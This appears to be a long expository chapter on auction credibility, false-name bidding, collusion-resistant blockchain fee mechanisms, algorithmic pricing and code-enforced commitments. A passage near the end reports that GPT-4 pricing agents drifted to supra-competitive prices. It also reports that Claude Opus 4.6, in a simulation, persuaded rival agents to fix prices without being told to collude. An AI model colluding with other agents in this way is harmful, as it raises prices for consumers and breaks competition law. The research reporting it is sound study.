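Even the first-price auction stops being credible if the best reserve depends on a cost that only the seller knows. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) gives an example with two bidders who each value an item at $1 or $2 with equal probability. The best reserve is $1 if the item costs the seller nothing and $2 if it costs 70 cents. A seller with no costs tells the first bidder that the reserve is $1 and gets a bid of $1.67. It then tells the second bidder that the reserve is $2. Half the time the second bidder pays $2, and otherwise the seller takes the $1.67, for an average of $1.83. Neither bidder can tell that the seller cheated, because each reserve is the best one for one of the two possible costs. Announcing one reserve publicly prevents this, and the rising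 clock is credible even without an announcement.

Another drawback of the clock is that it shows the seller what the losers would have paid, which the seller can use against them in the next auction. Suppose three bidders have values of $100, $10 and $1, and no value can exceed $100. On a clock that rises in $1 steps, the third bidder accepts $1 and refuses $2, so the seller learns its exact value, although it doesn't need that to set the price at $10. A falling clock stops at $10, so the seller learns only that the third bidder's value is below $10. But the seller starts a falling clock by asking who would pay $100, so it learns the winner's value before it knows the price. It can then falsely claim that a second bidder also said yes, and charge the winner $100.

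*Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* (Nakamura and Okamoto, 2026) proves that this conflict is unavoidable for second-price auctions in which the seller questions at least three bidders privately and without randomness. The seller can hide the differences between losing values only if its first informative question separates the highest possible value from all the others, and the answer to that question gives the seller an opportunity to cheat.

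### Two rounds and a fine

Ferreira and Weinberg get around the three-way choice by assuming that the operator cannot break a commitment scheme. Their auction needs two rounds:

1. Each bidder sends the operator a commitment to its bid, and the operator forwards every commitment to all the other bidders.
2. After the deadline, each bidder opens its commitment, and the operator forwards the opened bids too.

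The bidder with the highest opened bid wins and pays the second-highest bid or the reserve price, whichever is greater. Unopened bids count as zero, and the bidders who submitted them pay a fine. The fine has to go to the winner, because an operator that collected the fines on its own fake bids would be paying itself.

The operator now has to choose its fake bids without knowing the real ones. A fake bid that it later opens works like a higher reserve, which lowers average revenue because the reserve is already at the level that maximizes it. With three bidders whose values are spread evenly up to $100, an honest operator's revenue averages $53.13. A fake bid of $89 would raise revenue if the real bids were $90, $60 and $40, but more often it would prevent a sale, and average revenue would fall to $26.38.

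The fine is meant to stop the operator from hiding a fake bid that turns out to be too high. Suppose there is one real bidder, whose value is $1 or $2 with equal probability, and the reserve is $1. An honest operator earns $1. A dishonest one commits to a fake bid of $2 and waits for the real bid. If the real bid is $2, the operator opens the fake one, and the real bidder wins the tie and pays $2. If the real bid is $1, the operator leaves the fake one closed and sells for $1. The dishonest operator therefore earns $1.50 on average. With a $1 fine for hiding the fake bid, it earns nothing when the real bid is $1, so its average drops to $1, the same as the honest operator's.

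The right fine depends on how likely very high values are. Let *F*(*v*) be the probability that a bidder's value is below *v*, and *f*(*v*) the density at *v*. The theory uses the quantity

*φ*(*v*) = *v* − (1 − *F*(*v*)) / *f*(*v*),

and the best reserve is the lowest value at which *φ* is not negative. The faster *φ* rises, the rarer very high values are.

| Probability that a value is at least *v* | *φ*(*v*) | Rise in *φ* per dollar | Sufficient fine |
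|---|---|---|---|
| (100 − *v*)/100, up to $100 | 2*v* − 100 | 2 | $50 |
| (50/*v*)², from $50 up | *v*/2 | 0.5 | $720,000 |
| 1/*v*, from $1 up | 0 | 0 | none |

If *φ* rises by at least $1 per dollar, the distribution has a monotone hazard rate. This means that as the price goes up, each further dollar loses at least as large a share of the remaining buyers as the one before. In the first row, raising the price from $50 to $51 loses one in 50 of the remaining buyers, and raising it from $90 to $91 loses one in ten. For all such distributions, a fine equal to the reserve makes the auction fully credible with any number of bidders.

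The second row is an example of a strongly regular distribution, for which *φ* rises by at least some fixed amount *α* per dollar. Here *α* is one half. Big spenders are rare but not very rare, since doubling the price leaves a quarter of the buyers. Ferreira and Weinberg can then promise only approximate credibility, which means that honesty earns at least a share 1 − *ε* of what the best undetectable cheating would. For *n* bidders and a reserve *r*, their proof uses a fine of

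*r* × (2*n*² / (*εα*))^((1 − *α*)/*α*) × (1 − *α*)^(−1/*α*).

With three bidders, a $50 reserve and *ε* set at 1%, the fine comes to $720,000. Nobody would deposit that much to bid on an hour of computing time, though a smaller fine might be enough.

A distribution is regular if *φ* never falls, but the third row shows that this condition is too weak. In that row, doubling the price halves the number of buyers, so every price earns $1 on average. Suppose the fine is $100. The operator commits to ten fake bids, starting at $10,000 and each 100 times the last, and opens only those that the real bidder can beat. If the real bid is below all of them, it opens them all and sells nothing. The operator makes a sale only once in 10,000 auctions, but those sales are so large that it earns at least $9.80 on average after fines. A larger fine doesn't help, because the operator can raise its fake bids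 in proportion.

But this failure has little bearing on real markets, because the tenth fake bid would be $10 billion trillion, which nobody can pay. If values have any upper limit, a fine just above that limit always makes the auction credible, because hiding a fake bid then costs more than any sale brings in. In practice, the distribution of values matters because it determines whether a smaller fine is enough.

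Honest bidders must also post the deposit, and they lose it if their connection fails between the rounds. The case for bidding honestly is also slightly weaker than in the ordinary second-price auction, because honesty is the best reply to honest rivals, whatever their values, but not to every strategy. For example, a rival might commit to an enormous bid and reveal it unless another bidder sends one particular commitment. The other bidder would then do best to send that commitment.

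### Messages that everybody sees

The two-round auction still lets the operator decide who hears what, and when. Chitra and colleagues describe how the operator could exploit this. At 10 p.m. the operator tells bidder A that the deadline has passed, and A opens its bid. The operator tells bidder B that the auction is still running, and at 10:20 it sends B a fake commitment based on A's bid. It closes the auction for B at 11 p.m., and each bidder sees what looks like a normal auction.

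If all messages go through a public channel, such as a blockchain, A and B see the same commitments and the same deadline. The operator can add messages but cannot delay, change or suppress anyone else's. Chitra and colleagues prove that the auction is then fully credible for every strongly regular distribution, with a fine of

*r* × (*n*/*α*)^((1 − *α*)/*α*) × (1/(1 − *α*))^(1/*α*).

For the three-bidder auction that needed a $720,000 fine, this gives a fine of $1,200. The auction can still fail for regular distributions in general. It also needs a channel that nobody can censor, because anyone who keeps an honest bidder's opening message off the blockchain until the deadline makes that bidder forfeit its deposit.

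Essaidi and colleagues combine commitments with a rising price clock. Bidders commit to their bids at the start, and to stay in as the price rises, they must raise their deposits with it. A fake bidder that stays in long enough to push up the price has by then deposited at least as much as the sale could bring in, so hiding its bid is no longer profitable. This auction is credible for every distribution with a finite best reserve, including the one for which no fixed fine is enough. Because the commitments fix the exact bids, the clock can rise in large steps. If the price doubles each time, it goes from $50 to $6,400 in seven steps, instead of 12,700 steps of 50 cents. The number of rounds is small on average but has no upper limit.

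All these auctions rely on bidders to check the messages they receive, which software can do every time. *Foundations of Platform-Assisted Auctions* (2025) makes this check part of the rules, so each participant's program ends by accepting or rejecting the auction. It also covers cases where the platform and the seller cheat together.

### Proving that hidden rules were followed

Revealing every bid makes cheating by the operator visible, but it also shows what each losing bidder would have paid. Public rules can expose the seller's private information too. A buyer who sees a reserve price and knows what the seller believes about demand may be able to calculate the seller's costs.

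*Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) retells a story about the poet Goethe, who wanted to find out what a publisher would pay for one of his poems. He left a secret minimum price with his lawyer and asked the publisher for an offer. The lawyer leaked the price, so the publisher could offer exactly that.

A zero-knowledge proof would have made the lawyer unnecessary. It convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a seller's secret reserve *s* is $70 and a buyer offers $60. The seller wants to prove that $60 is too low without disclosing the $70:

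1. Before the offer, the seller posts the Pedersen commitment *C* = *g*^70 × *h*^*r*, where *r* is random and the buyer has chosen *h*.
2. After the offer, both sides calculate *C*/*g*^61, which is a commitment to *s* − 61, in this case 9.
3. The seller writes 9 in binary as 001001, commits to each of the six digits separately, and proves that each is 0 or 1.
4. The buyer raises the six commitments to the powers 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 and multiplies the results. The product has to equal *C*/*g*^61.

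Six binary digits can only represent a number from 0 to 63, so *s* is at least 61. The buyer learns only that the reserve is between $61 and $124.

The third step works because a commitment to 0 is a power of *h*, and a commitment to 1 becomes one when divided by *g*. So the seller has to show that it knows the exponent *x* in *y* = *h*^*x*, where *y* is either the commitment or the commitment divided by *g*. To prove this for a single *y*, the seller picks a random *k* and sends *t* = *h*^*k*. The buyer replies with a random number *e*, the seller answers *z* = *k* + *ex*, and the buyer checks that *h*^*z* = *t* × *y*^*e*. Somebody who doesn't know *x* can prepare an answer to one value of *e* but not to two. The answer reveals nothing about *x*, because the secret *k* masks it. To cover both values of *y*, the seller runs two proofs and may split *e* between them as it likes. This lets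 it fake one proof but not both, and the buyer can't tell which is real.

Canetti and colleagues show that proofs of this kind can cover any mechanism. The operator commits to its complete rules and proves in advance that, for example, honesty is the best strategy under them. After the bids arrive, it proves that the result follows from those rules. It never has to disclose the rules. The guarantee depends on certain mathematical problems being hard, and there is a tiny probability of error. Canetti and colleagues say that honest participants need hardly more computing power than they would with public rules.

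However, the operator still sees the bids, and the proof doesn't show whether any of them are fake. An operator that reads the $90 bid and then enters $89 under another name can truthfully prove that it followed the second-price rule. The proofs therefore have to be combined with commitments or with a way to hide the bids from the operator.

### Computing the result without an operator

Several computers can calculate the result together without any of them seeing a bid. Each bidder splits its bid into random pieces and sends one piece to each computer. For example, a bid of $90 might become 412, 755 and 923, which add up to 2,090, and the last three digits of that sum give the bid. Each piece alone is a random number, so a computer can't work out the bid from the piece it receives.

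To add the bids, each computer adds its own two pieces, which gives 620, 146 and 384. These sum to 1,150, and dropping the first digit leaves the correct total, 150. An auction also has to compare bids, which takes the computers several rounds of messages. At the end they put together only the pieces of the winner's identity and the price. No one has seen the $90 bid, so no one knows that $89 would be a profitable fake. A fake bid made without seeing the others would again work only like a higher reserve.

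Ferreira and Weinberg object that most such methods assume that a majority of the participants are honest. If the bidders' own computers do the calculation, an operator can create thousands of fake bidders and become the majority. A fixed group of known companies avoids this, but its members could collude, as could the committees that decrypt sealed orders. Ferreira and Weinberg add that these methods are often extremely complex and need far more than two rounds.

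### How much time there is

Researchers mostly measure the length of these auctions in rounds rather than milliseconds, so the table estimates their speed by allowing 50 milliseconds for each message and its reply and ignoring computing time. The clock auctions have three bidders, with values spread evenly up to $100, and a reserve price of $50.

| Auction | Rounds | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First-price, sealed bids | 1 | 50 milliseconds |
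| Two rounds with fines | 2 | 100 milliseconds |
| Rising clock, 50-cent steps | about 19 | about 1 second |
| Rising clock, one-cent steps | about 940 | 47 seconds |

Lovén and colleagues give 200 milliseconds as an example of how quickly a personal AI agent needs a response from nearby computing services. The two-round auction could just about finish in that time. Within one data centre, where messages take well under a millisecond, it could finish in a few milliseconds. But each deadline has to leave enough time for the slowest honest bidder, which would otherwise lose its deposit. Public broadcast over Ethereum is much too slow, because blocks are 12 seconds apart and bids have to be opened in a later block than the commitments.

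A joint calculation that needed 20 rounds of messages would take a second between distant computers. Putting all the computers in one building would make it much faster, but they would then be more likely to have the same owner. Zero-knowledge proofs need not delay the decision, since the operator can announce the result immediately and deliver the proof later. Until the proof arrives, though, the bidders must rely on the operator's word, and a program may have run thousands more auctions by then.

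Where even two rounds are too many, the operator can be paid a fixed fee, whatever the winners pay, so that it gains nothing by adding a bid of $89. Lovén and colleagues prove that separating the operator from the revenue can make a service market credible, but even a small ownership stake in the sellers restores the incentive to cheat. The separation also leaves the suppliers' incentives unchanged. A firm that bundles computing services and gets a share of what buyers pay for its bundle can profit by understating its capacity, and neither a fixed fee for the operator nor commitments prevent this. Lovén and colleagues offer a payment rule that does, but it works only if the firm's costs are known.

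## Fake identities and side deals

Under a strategy-proof rule, no participant can gain by misreporting while everybody else's reports stay the same. This guarantee does not cover somebody who controls several reports, or two participants who have made a deal. People need time and effort to recruit a front man or negotiate with a rival. But the owner of a software agent can start a second copy in seconds and give it another account, and copies of the same program can often predict each other without communicating.

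A bidder in a second-price auction for one item gains nothing by bidding under a second name, because the extra bid can only raise the price it pays. This changes when a seller offers several items together. Suppose the seller has two hours of computing time. Bidder A values each hour at $6 and the pair at $12. Bidder B needs both hours for its job, so it values the pair at $8 and a single hour at nothing.

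As in the choice of a maintenance slot, the seller uses the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each bidder for the loss its presence causes the others. Let *v*ⱼ(*x*) be what bidder *j* says an allocation *x* is worth to it, and let *x*\* be the allocation with the highest total. Bidder *i* then pays

max over *x* of Σ *v*ⱼ(*x*) − Σ *v*ⱼ(*x*\*),

where both sums run over all bidders except *i*. Under one name, A wins both hours. B would have gained $8 without A and now gains nothing, so A pays $8.

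Now A enters as two bidders. A1 bids $6 for the first hour and A2 bids $6 for the second, and each wins. Without A1, B would win both hours, and the others would get $8 of value. With A1, they get only $6, from A2's hour. A1 therefore pays the $2 difference, and so does A2. A gets the same two hours for $4 instead of $8. If it had bid $8 under each name, it would have paid nothing.

*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) analysed this manipulation, which economists call false-name bidding. It can also give the goods to a bidder who values them less. In an example from *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010), one agent values a pair of items at $80 and its rival values the pair at $100. The agent bids $80 for one item under one name and $80 for the other under a second name, wins both and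 pays $40 in total.

Splitting a bid can also backfire. If B wanted just one hour, either of the two, and valued it at $5, A would pay $5 under one name and $10 under two. Splitting works in the original example because A1 and A2 are worth more together than separately. Adding A1 to an auction with only B leaves the highest total at $8, but adding A1 when A2 is already there raises it from $8 to $12. Yokoo and colleagues prove that the mechanism is safe if a newcomer never adds more to a larger group of bidders than to a smaller one. This holds, for example, if the items are identical and each further one is worth no more to a bidder than the last. But the condition fails when some buyers need a combination of items, which Conitzer and Yokoo point out is often why sellers auction items together.

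### What it costs to make extra names useless

A rule is false-name-proof if honest bidding under a single name is a dominant strategy even for bidders who could use more names. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no such rule can always give the items to whoever values them most. Their argument works with the numbers above:

1. Suppose A1 and A2 really are different bidders. An efficient rule gives them one hour each, since $12 is more than B's $8. It would do the same if A1 valued its hour at only $2.01, and it could not charge such a bidder more than $2.01. If honesty is the best strategy, a winner's price cannot depend on its own bid, so A1 pays at most $2.01 when its value is $6 too. The same is true of A2.
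2. Now suppose A is one bidder who values each hour at $6. It could get both for at most $4.02 by splitting in two, so a false-name-proof rule cannot charge it more than that under one name.
3. Finally, suppose A values each hour at only $3. An efficient rule gives both hours to B. But A can claim to value them at $6 each, get them for at most $4.02 and come out at least $1.98 ahead. Honesty is therefore not its best strategy.

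According to *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012), no false-name-proof auction of *m* items can guarantee more than 2/(*m* + 1) of the best possible total value, given a minor technical condition. This limit is two thirds for two items and 18% for ten. If the rule must also withstand bidders who withdraw some of their bids afterwards, the limit falls to 1/*m*, or 10% for ten items.

A very simple rule, selling all the items as one bundle in a second-price auction, reaches the lower limit. A then pays $8 however many names it uses. The rule does badly when ten bidders each want a different item, because nine of them get nothing. These limits describe the worst case, and a false-name-proof auction may do well most of the time.

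The results are worse in other markets. When a buyer hires a team of suppliers, one supplier may pose as several and collect a payment for each. *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (2011) proves that a rule that removes this temptation can overpay by a factor that grows at least in proportion to 2^*n*, where *n* is the number of separate parts of the job. Other auctions spread through a social network as bidders invite more bidders. For these, *Sybil-Proof Diffusion Auction in Social Networks* (2022) finds that a rule that withstands fake invitees, never loses money and never makes bidders worse off cannot guarantee any positive share of the possible value.

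Fake identities affect voting most directly, since a voter with enough names can outvote everyone else. Conitzer and Yokoo explain that the best false-name-proof rule for choosing between two options is to pick an option if all votes are for it and otherwise to toss a coin. Under this rule, if 100 agents prefer one option and a single agent prefers the other, each option has a 50% chance of winning.

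### Identity checks and entry costs

Designers can avoid much of this loss if extra names are hard to get. A seller could ask for government identity numbers, but Conitzer and Yokoo expect that most users would refuse. A limit on accounts per internet address has to be generous, because many people may share an address. Puzzles that people can solve and programs cannot were once a partial defence against bulk registration, though they never stopped anyone from opening a few accounts by hand. They make no sense in a market meant for software. Designers can also check who vouches for whom. A cheat can create a thousand accounts that all vouch for each other, but will find it harder to get honest participants to vouch for them, so few links will connect the fake accounts to the rest.

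The seller may not need to check every bidder. In *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, Conitzer proposes looking at the bids first and then checking only whether the bids in certain groups came from different agents. In the computing auction, the seller could ask A1 and A2 to prove that they have different owners, without checking B. When the bidders are software, the seller has to check who owns them, because A1 and A2 may run different programs on different machines and still send their profits to the same account.

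An entry fee doesn't require identifying bidders, but it may have to be high. By bidding $8 under each of two names, A avoids the $8 it would pay under one. The second name therefore saves more than it costs unless the fee per name is at least $8. A refundable deposit would not deter A, because A would get it back. The fee has to apply to every auction, since an identity that costs $8 once and then works in a thousand similar auctions can save its owner $8,000. Honest bidders have to pay the fee too. A gains only $4 by bidding honestly under one name, so an $8 fee would keep it out of the auction.

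Even a small cost per name can help a great deal in voting. Suppose winning is worth at most $1 to any voter and each name after the first costs one cent. The organiser could give an option a 50% chance of winning, plus one percentage point for each vote it leads by. A fake vote then costs one cent and raises the voter's expected gain by at most one cent. With 100 votes against one, the majority wins for certain instead of half the time.

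Deposits help against a cheat who abandons names after the auction. In another of Conitzer and Yokoo's examples, one bidder offers $100 for items X and Y together, another offers $40 for X, and the cheat values Y at $20. The cheat would lose if it bid honestly. If it bids $100 for X under one name and $60 for Y under another, it wins both and owes $40 for X and nothing for Y. It then ignores messages about X and keeps Y for free. If every bidder had to deposit its full bid in advance, the seller could take the $40 from the deposit.

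### Three demands on a fee auction

Besides using a false name to pose as two people, a participant can make a side deal with another so that the two act as one. In the auction for a single hour of computing time, the $60 bidder could agree to stay out so that the $90 bidder pays $40 instead of $60, and the two could split the $20 saved. The auctioneer can also join such a deal, and blockchains have given economists a reason to study that case closely.

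A block has limited room, so users bid fees to have their transactions included. The block producer (called a miner in much of this literature) sees the bids and decides which to include. A program on the blockchain then enforces the payments. It can pass them to the producer or burn them, which means destroying the money. A good fee auction should meet three demands:

- Users do best by following the bidding rule, whatever the others bid.
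- The producer does best by including the transactions it is supposed to include, and gains nothing by adding fake ones.
- The producer and users cannot gain by making a deal.

A fixed fee that the program burns meets all three if the block has room for everyone willing to pay it. Suppose the fee is $2. A user who values inclusion at $5 pays $2 and could not lower the fee by lying. The producer gets none of the fee, so it has no reason to add fake transactions. A secret discount for a user who values inclusion at $1 would not help the producer either, because including that transaction would still burn $2. If the producer kept the fee instead, it and that user could share a gain of $1.

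The trouble starts when the block is full. Suppose there is one place left and two users value it at $5 and $9. Both will pay $2, and if the $5 user gets the place, the $9 user and the producer can do better by agreeing on a bribe. The familiar auctions fail in other ways:

| Rule when demand exceeds space | Honest users | Honest producer | No gain for all of them together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auction | no | yes | yes |
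| Second-price auction, nothing burned | yes | no | yes |
| Fixed burned fee, no tips | yes | yes | no |

Ethereum's fee rule, EIP-1559, burns a base fee that adjusts to demand and lets users add a tip for the block producer. When a block is full, the rule works roughly like a first-price auction. *Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Chung, Roughgarden and Shi, 2024) reports that 5,840 of the 256,595 blocks Ethereum produced between 1 January and 5 February 2024 were full, or about 2.3%.

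### Which deals count as collusion

Whether a rule resists collusion depends on whom the colluders are taking money from. Tim Roughgarden's definition, called OCA-proofness after "off-chain agreement", treats the producer and all the users as one group. It requires that some simple bidding rule, which each user can follow without consulting the others, gives the group the largest possible total payoff. If this requirement is met, the group cannot collude to take money from the protocol, for instance by avoiding a burned fee.

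Hao Chung and Elaine Shi's stricter definition, side-contract-proofness, requires that no coalition of the producer and up to *c* users can gain by departing from the rules, even at the expense of other users.

Gafni and Yaish (2024), in *Barriers to Collusion-resistant Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, distinguish side-contract-proofness from OCA-proofness using an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid. In a scaled-up version of their example, three bidders value a place at $80, $40 and $20. If all bid honestly, the $80 bidder wins and the producer gets $20. But the producer can persuade the $40 bidder to bid $160. That bidder then wins and pays $20 for a place it values at $40, so the two together get $40 instead of $20. The auction is therefore not side-contract-proof. It is still OCA-proof, because moving the place from the $80 bidder to the $40 bidder loses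 the whole group $40.

Chung, Roughgarden and Shi add an intermediate definition, global side-contract-proofness. Like Roughgarden's, it treats everyone as one group, but it requires that the group do best when each member follows the bidding rule that is best for them individually. Roughgarden's definition is easier to satisfy because it allows the group a different bidding rule.

### Why no rule meets all three demands

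Chung and Shi proved in 2023 that when space is limited, no fee auction can both make honesty a dominant strategy for users and be side-contract-proof, even against a coalition of just the producer and one user. Using chance to pick the winners does not help. The only exception is a rule that never includes anything.

This left open whether Roughgarden's weaker definition was achievable. For rules without chance and a block with one place, Gafni and Yaish show in a few steps that it is not:

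1. The place must go to the highest bidder, and the burned amount must always be the same, say *r*. Otherwise the producer and the highest bidder could gain by deleting other bids or adding fake ones until they got a better result.
2. If honesty is the best strategy for users, the winner must pay the lowest bid with which it would still have won. That is the second-highest bid or *r*, whichever is greater.
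3. The producer keeps whatever the winner pays above *r*, so it can gain by inventing a bid just below the highest.
4. The producer loses this opportunity only if *r* is so high that nobody ever wins.

Chung and colleagues reach the same conclusion for blocks of any limited size, even if the rule uses chance, as long as it asks users to bid their true values. They also found a rule that meets the three demands by asking for something other than true values, but they call it contrived. It works only because Roughgarden's definition lets the group use a different bidding rule from the one that is best for each user, a loophole that global side-contract-proofness closes.

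Gafni and Yaish also found a limit on auctions of a single place that use chance, treat all bidders alike and meet all three demands. For any such auction, there is some value *v* at which a lone bidder and the producer together end up with at most 0.842*v*, counting burned money as lost, whereas the ideal is *v*. The auction also cannot give a lone bidder the place with a probability above about 0.914, however much the bidder offers.

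The 0.842 is a ceiling on the worst case, and nobody has found an auction that reaches it. It applies only to auctions that meet all three demands, so it does not estimate what Ethereum loses, because Ethereum's rule does not meet them all. A designer who gives up one demand can exceed the ceiling. For example, a second-price auction without burning is fully efficient if everyone is honest. A result by Chung and colleagues, published at about the same time, appears to make the ceiling obsolete. For rules under which bidders are meant to report their true values, their intermediate definition amounts to the condition that Gafni and Yaish use, so the only auction left in this class is the one that never sells.

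### What posted prices and cryptography recover

These proofs assume that colluders trust each other completely. *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices* (Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick, 2024) drops that assumption. Suppose the protocol sets a price of $10, which the producer keeps, and the only user values inclusion at $5. The producer could let the user buy at $10 and secretly return $6. The user would gain $1 and the producer $4. But a user who values inclusion at $20 would soon learn to claim the same refund and pay $4 instead of $10, so the producer would lose $6.

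Ferreira and colleagues therefore count a deal as a threat only if its members have no reason to cheat each other and each expects to gain on average. With a single user, many fixed prices are then safe. If the user's value is equally likely to be anything up to $100 and nothing is burned, the most profitable price is $50, the same as the best reserve price in the earlier auctions. At $70, the producer and the user would both gain on average from a secret cut to $50. At $50 or less, any cut costs the producer money, so no deal appeals to both. With a burned fee of $20, the highest safe price rises to $60.

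The theorem covers only one user at a time, so it does not solve the problem of a full block. It also relies on distrust, which software may reduce. For instance, if the producer could verify that the user's agent always reports its true value, the $20 user could no longer pass itself off as the $5 user.

Cryptography helps with another part of the problem. *Foundations of Platform-Assisted Auctions* studies auctions that a platform runs for a separate seller, where anyone may register under any number of names. Its basic design is a rising-clock auction with a reserve price, in which the platform earns a fixed fee. Honesty is then the best strategy for each buyer, for the platform, and for the platform colluding with one buyer. If buyers' values follow a natural distribution, honesty is also best on average for the seller, whether acting alone or colluding with the platform.

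The paper proves that four limits of this design are hard to escape:

- The platform's fee cannot depend on what the auction earns.
- The platform has to publish some information where everyone can see it.
- No auction that is honest for buyers can also withstand a platform that colludes with two of them.
- Protection against the seller and the platform together holds only on average. If it had to hold for every combination of buyers' values, the auction could never earn more than some posted price would.

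The deal between the $90 and $60 bidders illustrates the third limit. The $60 bidder can lower the price by leaving the clock auction early, without any action by the platform.

Cryptography removes a fifth limit, time. The clock needs as many rounds as there are possible prices, while the encrypted version needs a small fixed number. At the end, the platform has to post only a short message to a blockchain. The total work grows roughly in proportion to the number of participants, whereas with general methods of joint secret computation it grows at least with the square of that number. The other four limits remain even if the calculation is perfectly secret and correct, because a fake bid is a valid input and colluders can agree on it beforehand.

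### High prices without an agreement

Colluders in these models agree on a plan, but pricing programs can end up with high prices without one. Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues tested this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two simulated firms sold competing products, and each used a simple learning program to set its prices. The program kept a table of how profitable each of 15 prices had been, given both firms' previous prices. It usually chose the price with the best record and sometimes tried another at random. It had no instruction to cooperate and no way to send messages.

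With a cost of 1 per unit, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the price a monopolist would choose was about 1.92. The programs settled on prices in between and earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made. That share fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, the other cut its price as well, and both returned to high prices within a few rounds. Human cartels use the same pattern of punishment and forgiveness to stop members from undercutting each other.

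Speed makes such an arrangement more stable. Suppose two sellers each earn $50 an hour at a high price, and a seller that slightly undercuts the other takes the whole $100 an hour until its rival responds. Undercutting brings in an extra $1,200 if the rival takes a day to respond, but only 1.4 cents if it takes one second, which is too little to justify starting a price war.

Economists disagree about how much these simulations prove. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. At one price change a day, 500,000 rounds would take nearly 1,400 years, but at one a second they would take less than six days. Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel examined the same type of program in *Artificial Collusion* (2022) and found no immediate reason for alarm. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argue that high prices may come from programs that stop experimenting too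 soon, rather than from a learned punishment strategy. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices became much more competitive when the programs also learned from the profits other prices would have earned.

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, many of which appear to have adopted pricing software from 2017 onwards. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and colleagues found that in places with two or three competing stations, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted it. The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from changes in pricing behaviour, and could not see how it worked.

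Language models can arrive at high prices without long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price. Agents told that undercutting a rival increases sales set lower prices than agents whose prompt stressed profitability, but both groups stayed above the competitive level. In their written plans, agents often mentioned wanting to avoid a price war, though the auction experiments with language models showed that such explanations are weak evidence of why a model acts. In a simulation by Ryan Lin and colleagues, language-model agents that sold several products divided the market, each concentrating on different products.

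Some agents make explicit agreements. In early 2026, the company Andon Labs had models run competing vending machines in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote to its rivals and persuaded them to charge the same prices. Its instructions were to make as much money as possible and did not mention collusion.

Competition law can in principle deal with a case like that, because there is an agreement and a written record of it. American law prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, and EU law prohibits agreements and concerted practices between firms. But a seller that keeps its price high because it expects its rival to match any cut has not agreed to anything, and American courts do not treat such parallel pricing as illegal in itself. In Calvano's experiment, an investigator would find no message, meeting or instruction to collude. The owners told their programs to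 make a profit, which is legal. The agents get all the information they use from prices they have to publish, so banning communication between them would change nothing.

A market designer can act against collusion without proving that anyone agreed to collude. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz let learning programs bid against each other repeatedly. The programs drifted towards bids far below what the item was worth to them in first-price auctions, but not in second-price auctions. First-price bidding also became more competitive when the auctioneer told bidders afterwards the lowest bid that would have won.

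## Commitments carried out by code

Pricing programs can keep prices high without an agreement because each responds to a price cut almost immediately. A person who threatened the same response would take hours to carry it out, and a rival might doubt that they would do it at all.

Suppose a firm that runs a computing market warns a trading agent that it will close the market for a day if the agent exploits a pricing error. The exploit would cost the firm $2,000, and the closure would cost it another $10,000 in lost sales. Once the agent has taken the $2,000, carrying out the threat would only add to the firm's losses, so the firm will probably keep the market open. An agent that works this out beforehand will ignore the warning.

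In 1965, the economist Reinhard Selten turned this reasoning into a formal test. Applying it means working backward from the last decision in a game to the first, finding what the player would do at each one. Strategies pass if each player would want to carry out every threat and promise in them when the time came. Economists call such strategies a subgame perfect equilibrium. The threat to close the market fails the test, and so do many promises. A buyer who has promised to pay after delivery is better off keeping the money once it has the goods, so a seller who foresees this will not deliver.

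Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a player can gain by giving up the option to back down. In the game of chicken, which Leskelä mentions in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

People usually make promises believable by having a reputation to lose or by signing contracts that courts enforce. Reputation matters little for an agent that its owner can delete and replace. *Agent Contracts* (2026) notes that many language-model agents exist for a single task, which makes penalizing the agent itself pointless. The penalty has to fall on the owner or, if nobody knows who the owner is, on money the owner deposited beforehand.

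### A response fixed in advance

A slow party can decide on its response at leisure and leave a machine to carry it out. For a fast agent to believe in that response and change its behaviour, four conditions have to hold:

1. A machine can detect the trigger. "More than 100 orders in a second" works as a trigger, but "unfair trading" does not.
2. The owner of the machine cannot cancel the response. Otherwise the agent can offer the firm $1,000 to reopen the market, and the firm will accept because a closed market costs it $10,000.
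3. The other side can check the first two conditions in advance. A secret safeguard may limit the damage, but it deters nobody.
4. The expected penalty is larger than what the agent can gain before the response takes effect.

A bond helps with the second condition. Closing the market hurts the firm, but keeping a forfeited bond earns it money, so it has no reason to back down. However, the firm now has a reason to accuse honest agents of cheating, and they will not deposit a bond if the firm alone decides who forfeits. A program with a published trigger makes that decision instead of the firm.

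### How large the bond has to be

A bond has to pass the same test as a fine. If an agent gains *g* dollars per second by cheating until a response stops it after *T* seconds, and then loses a bond *B* with probability *p*, the bond deters it if

*p* × *B* > *g* × *T*.

The table shows the bond needed when *g* is $2,000 and *p* is 0.8.

| Who responds | Delay | Gain before the response | Bond must exceed | Yearly cost of the bond at 5% interest |
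|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 20 minutes | $2.4 million | $3 million | $150,000 |
| A program on Ethereum, one block later | 12 seconds | $24,000 | $30,000 | $1,500 |
| A program on the market's own computers | half a second | $1,000 | $1,250 | $62.50 |

A program may be worse than a person at recognising a cheat, but its speed matters more. The half-second program would need a $3 million bond only if it caught at most one cheat in 3,000.

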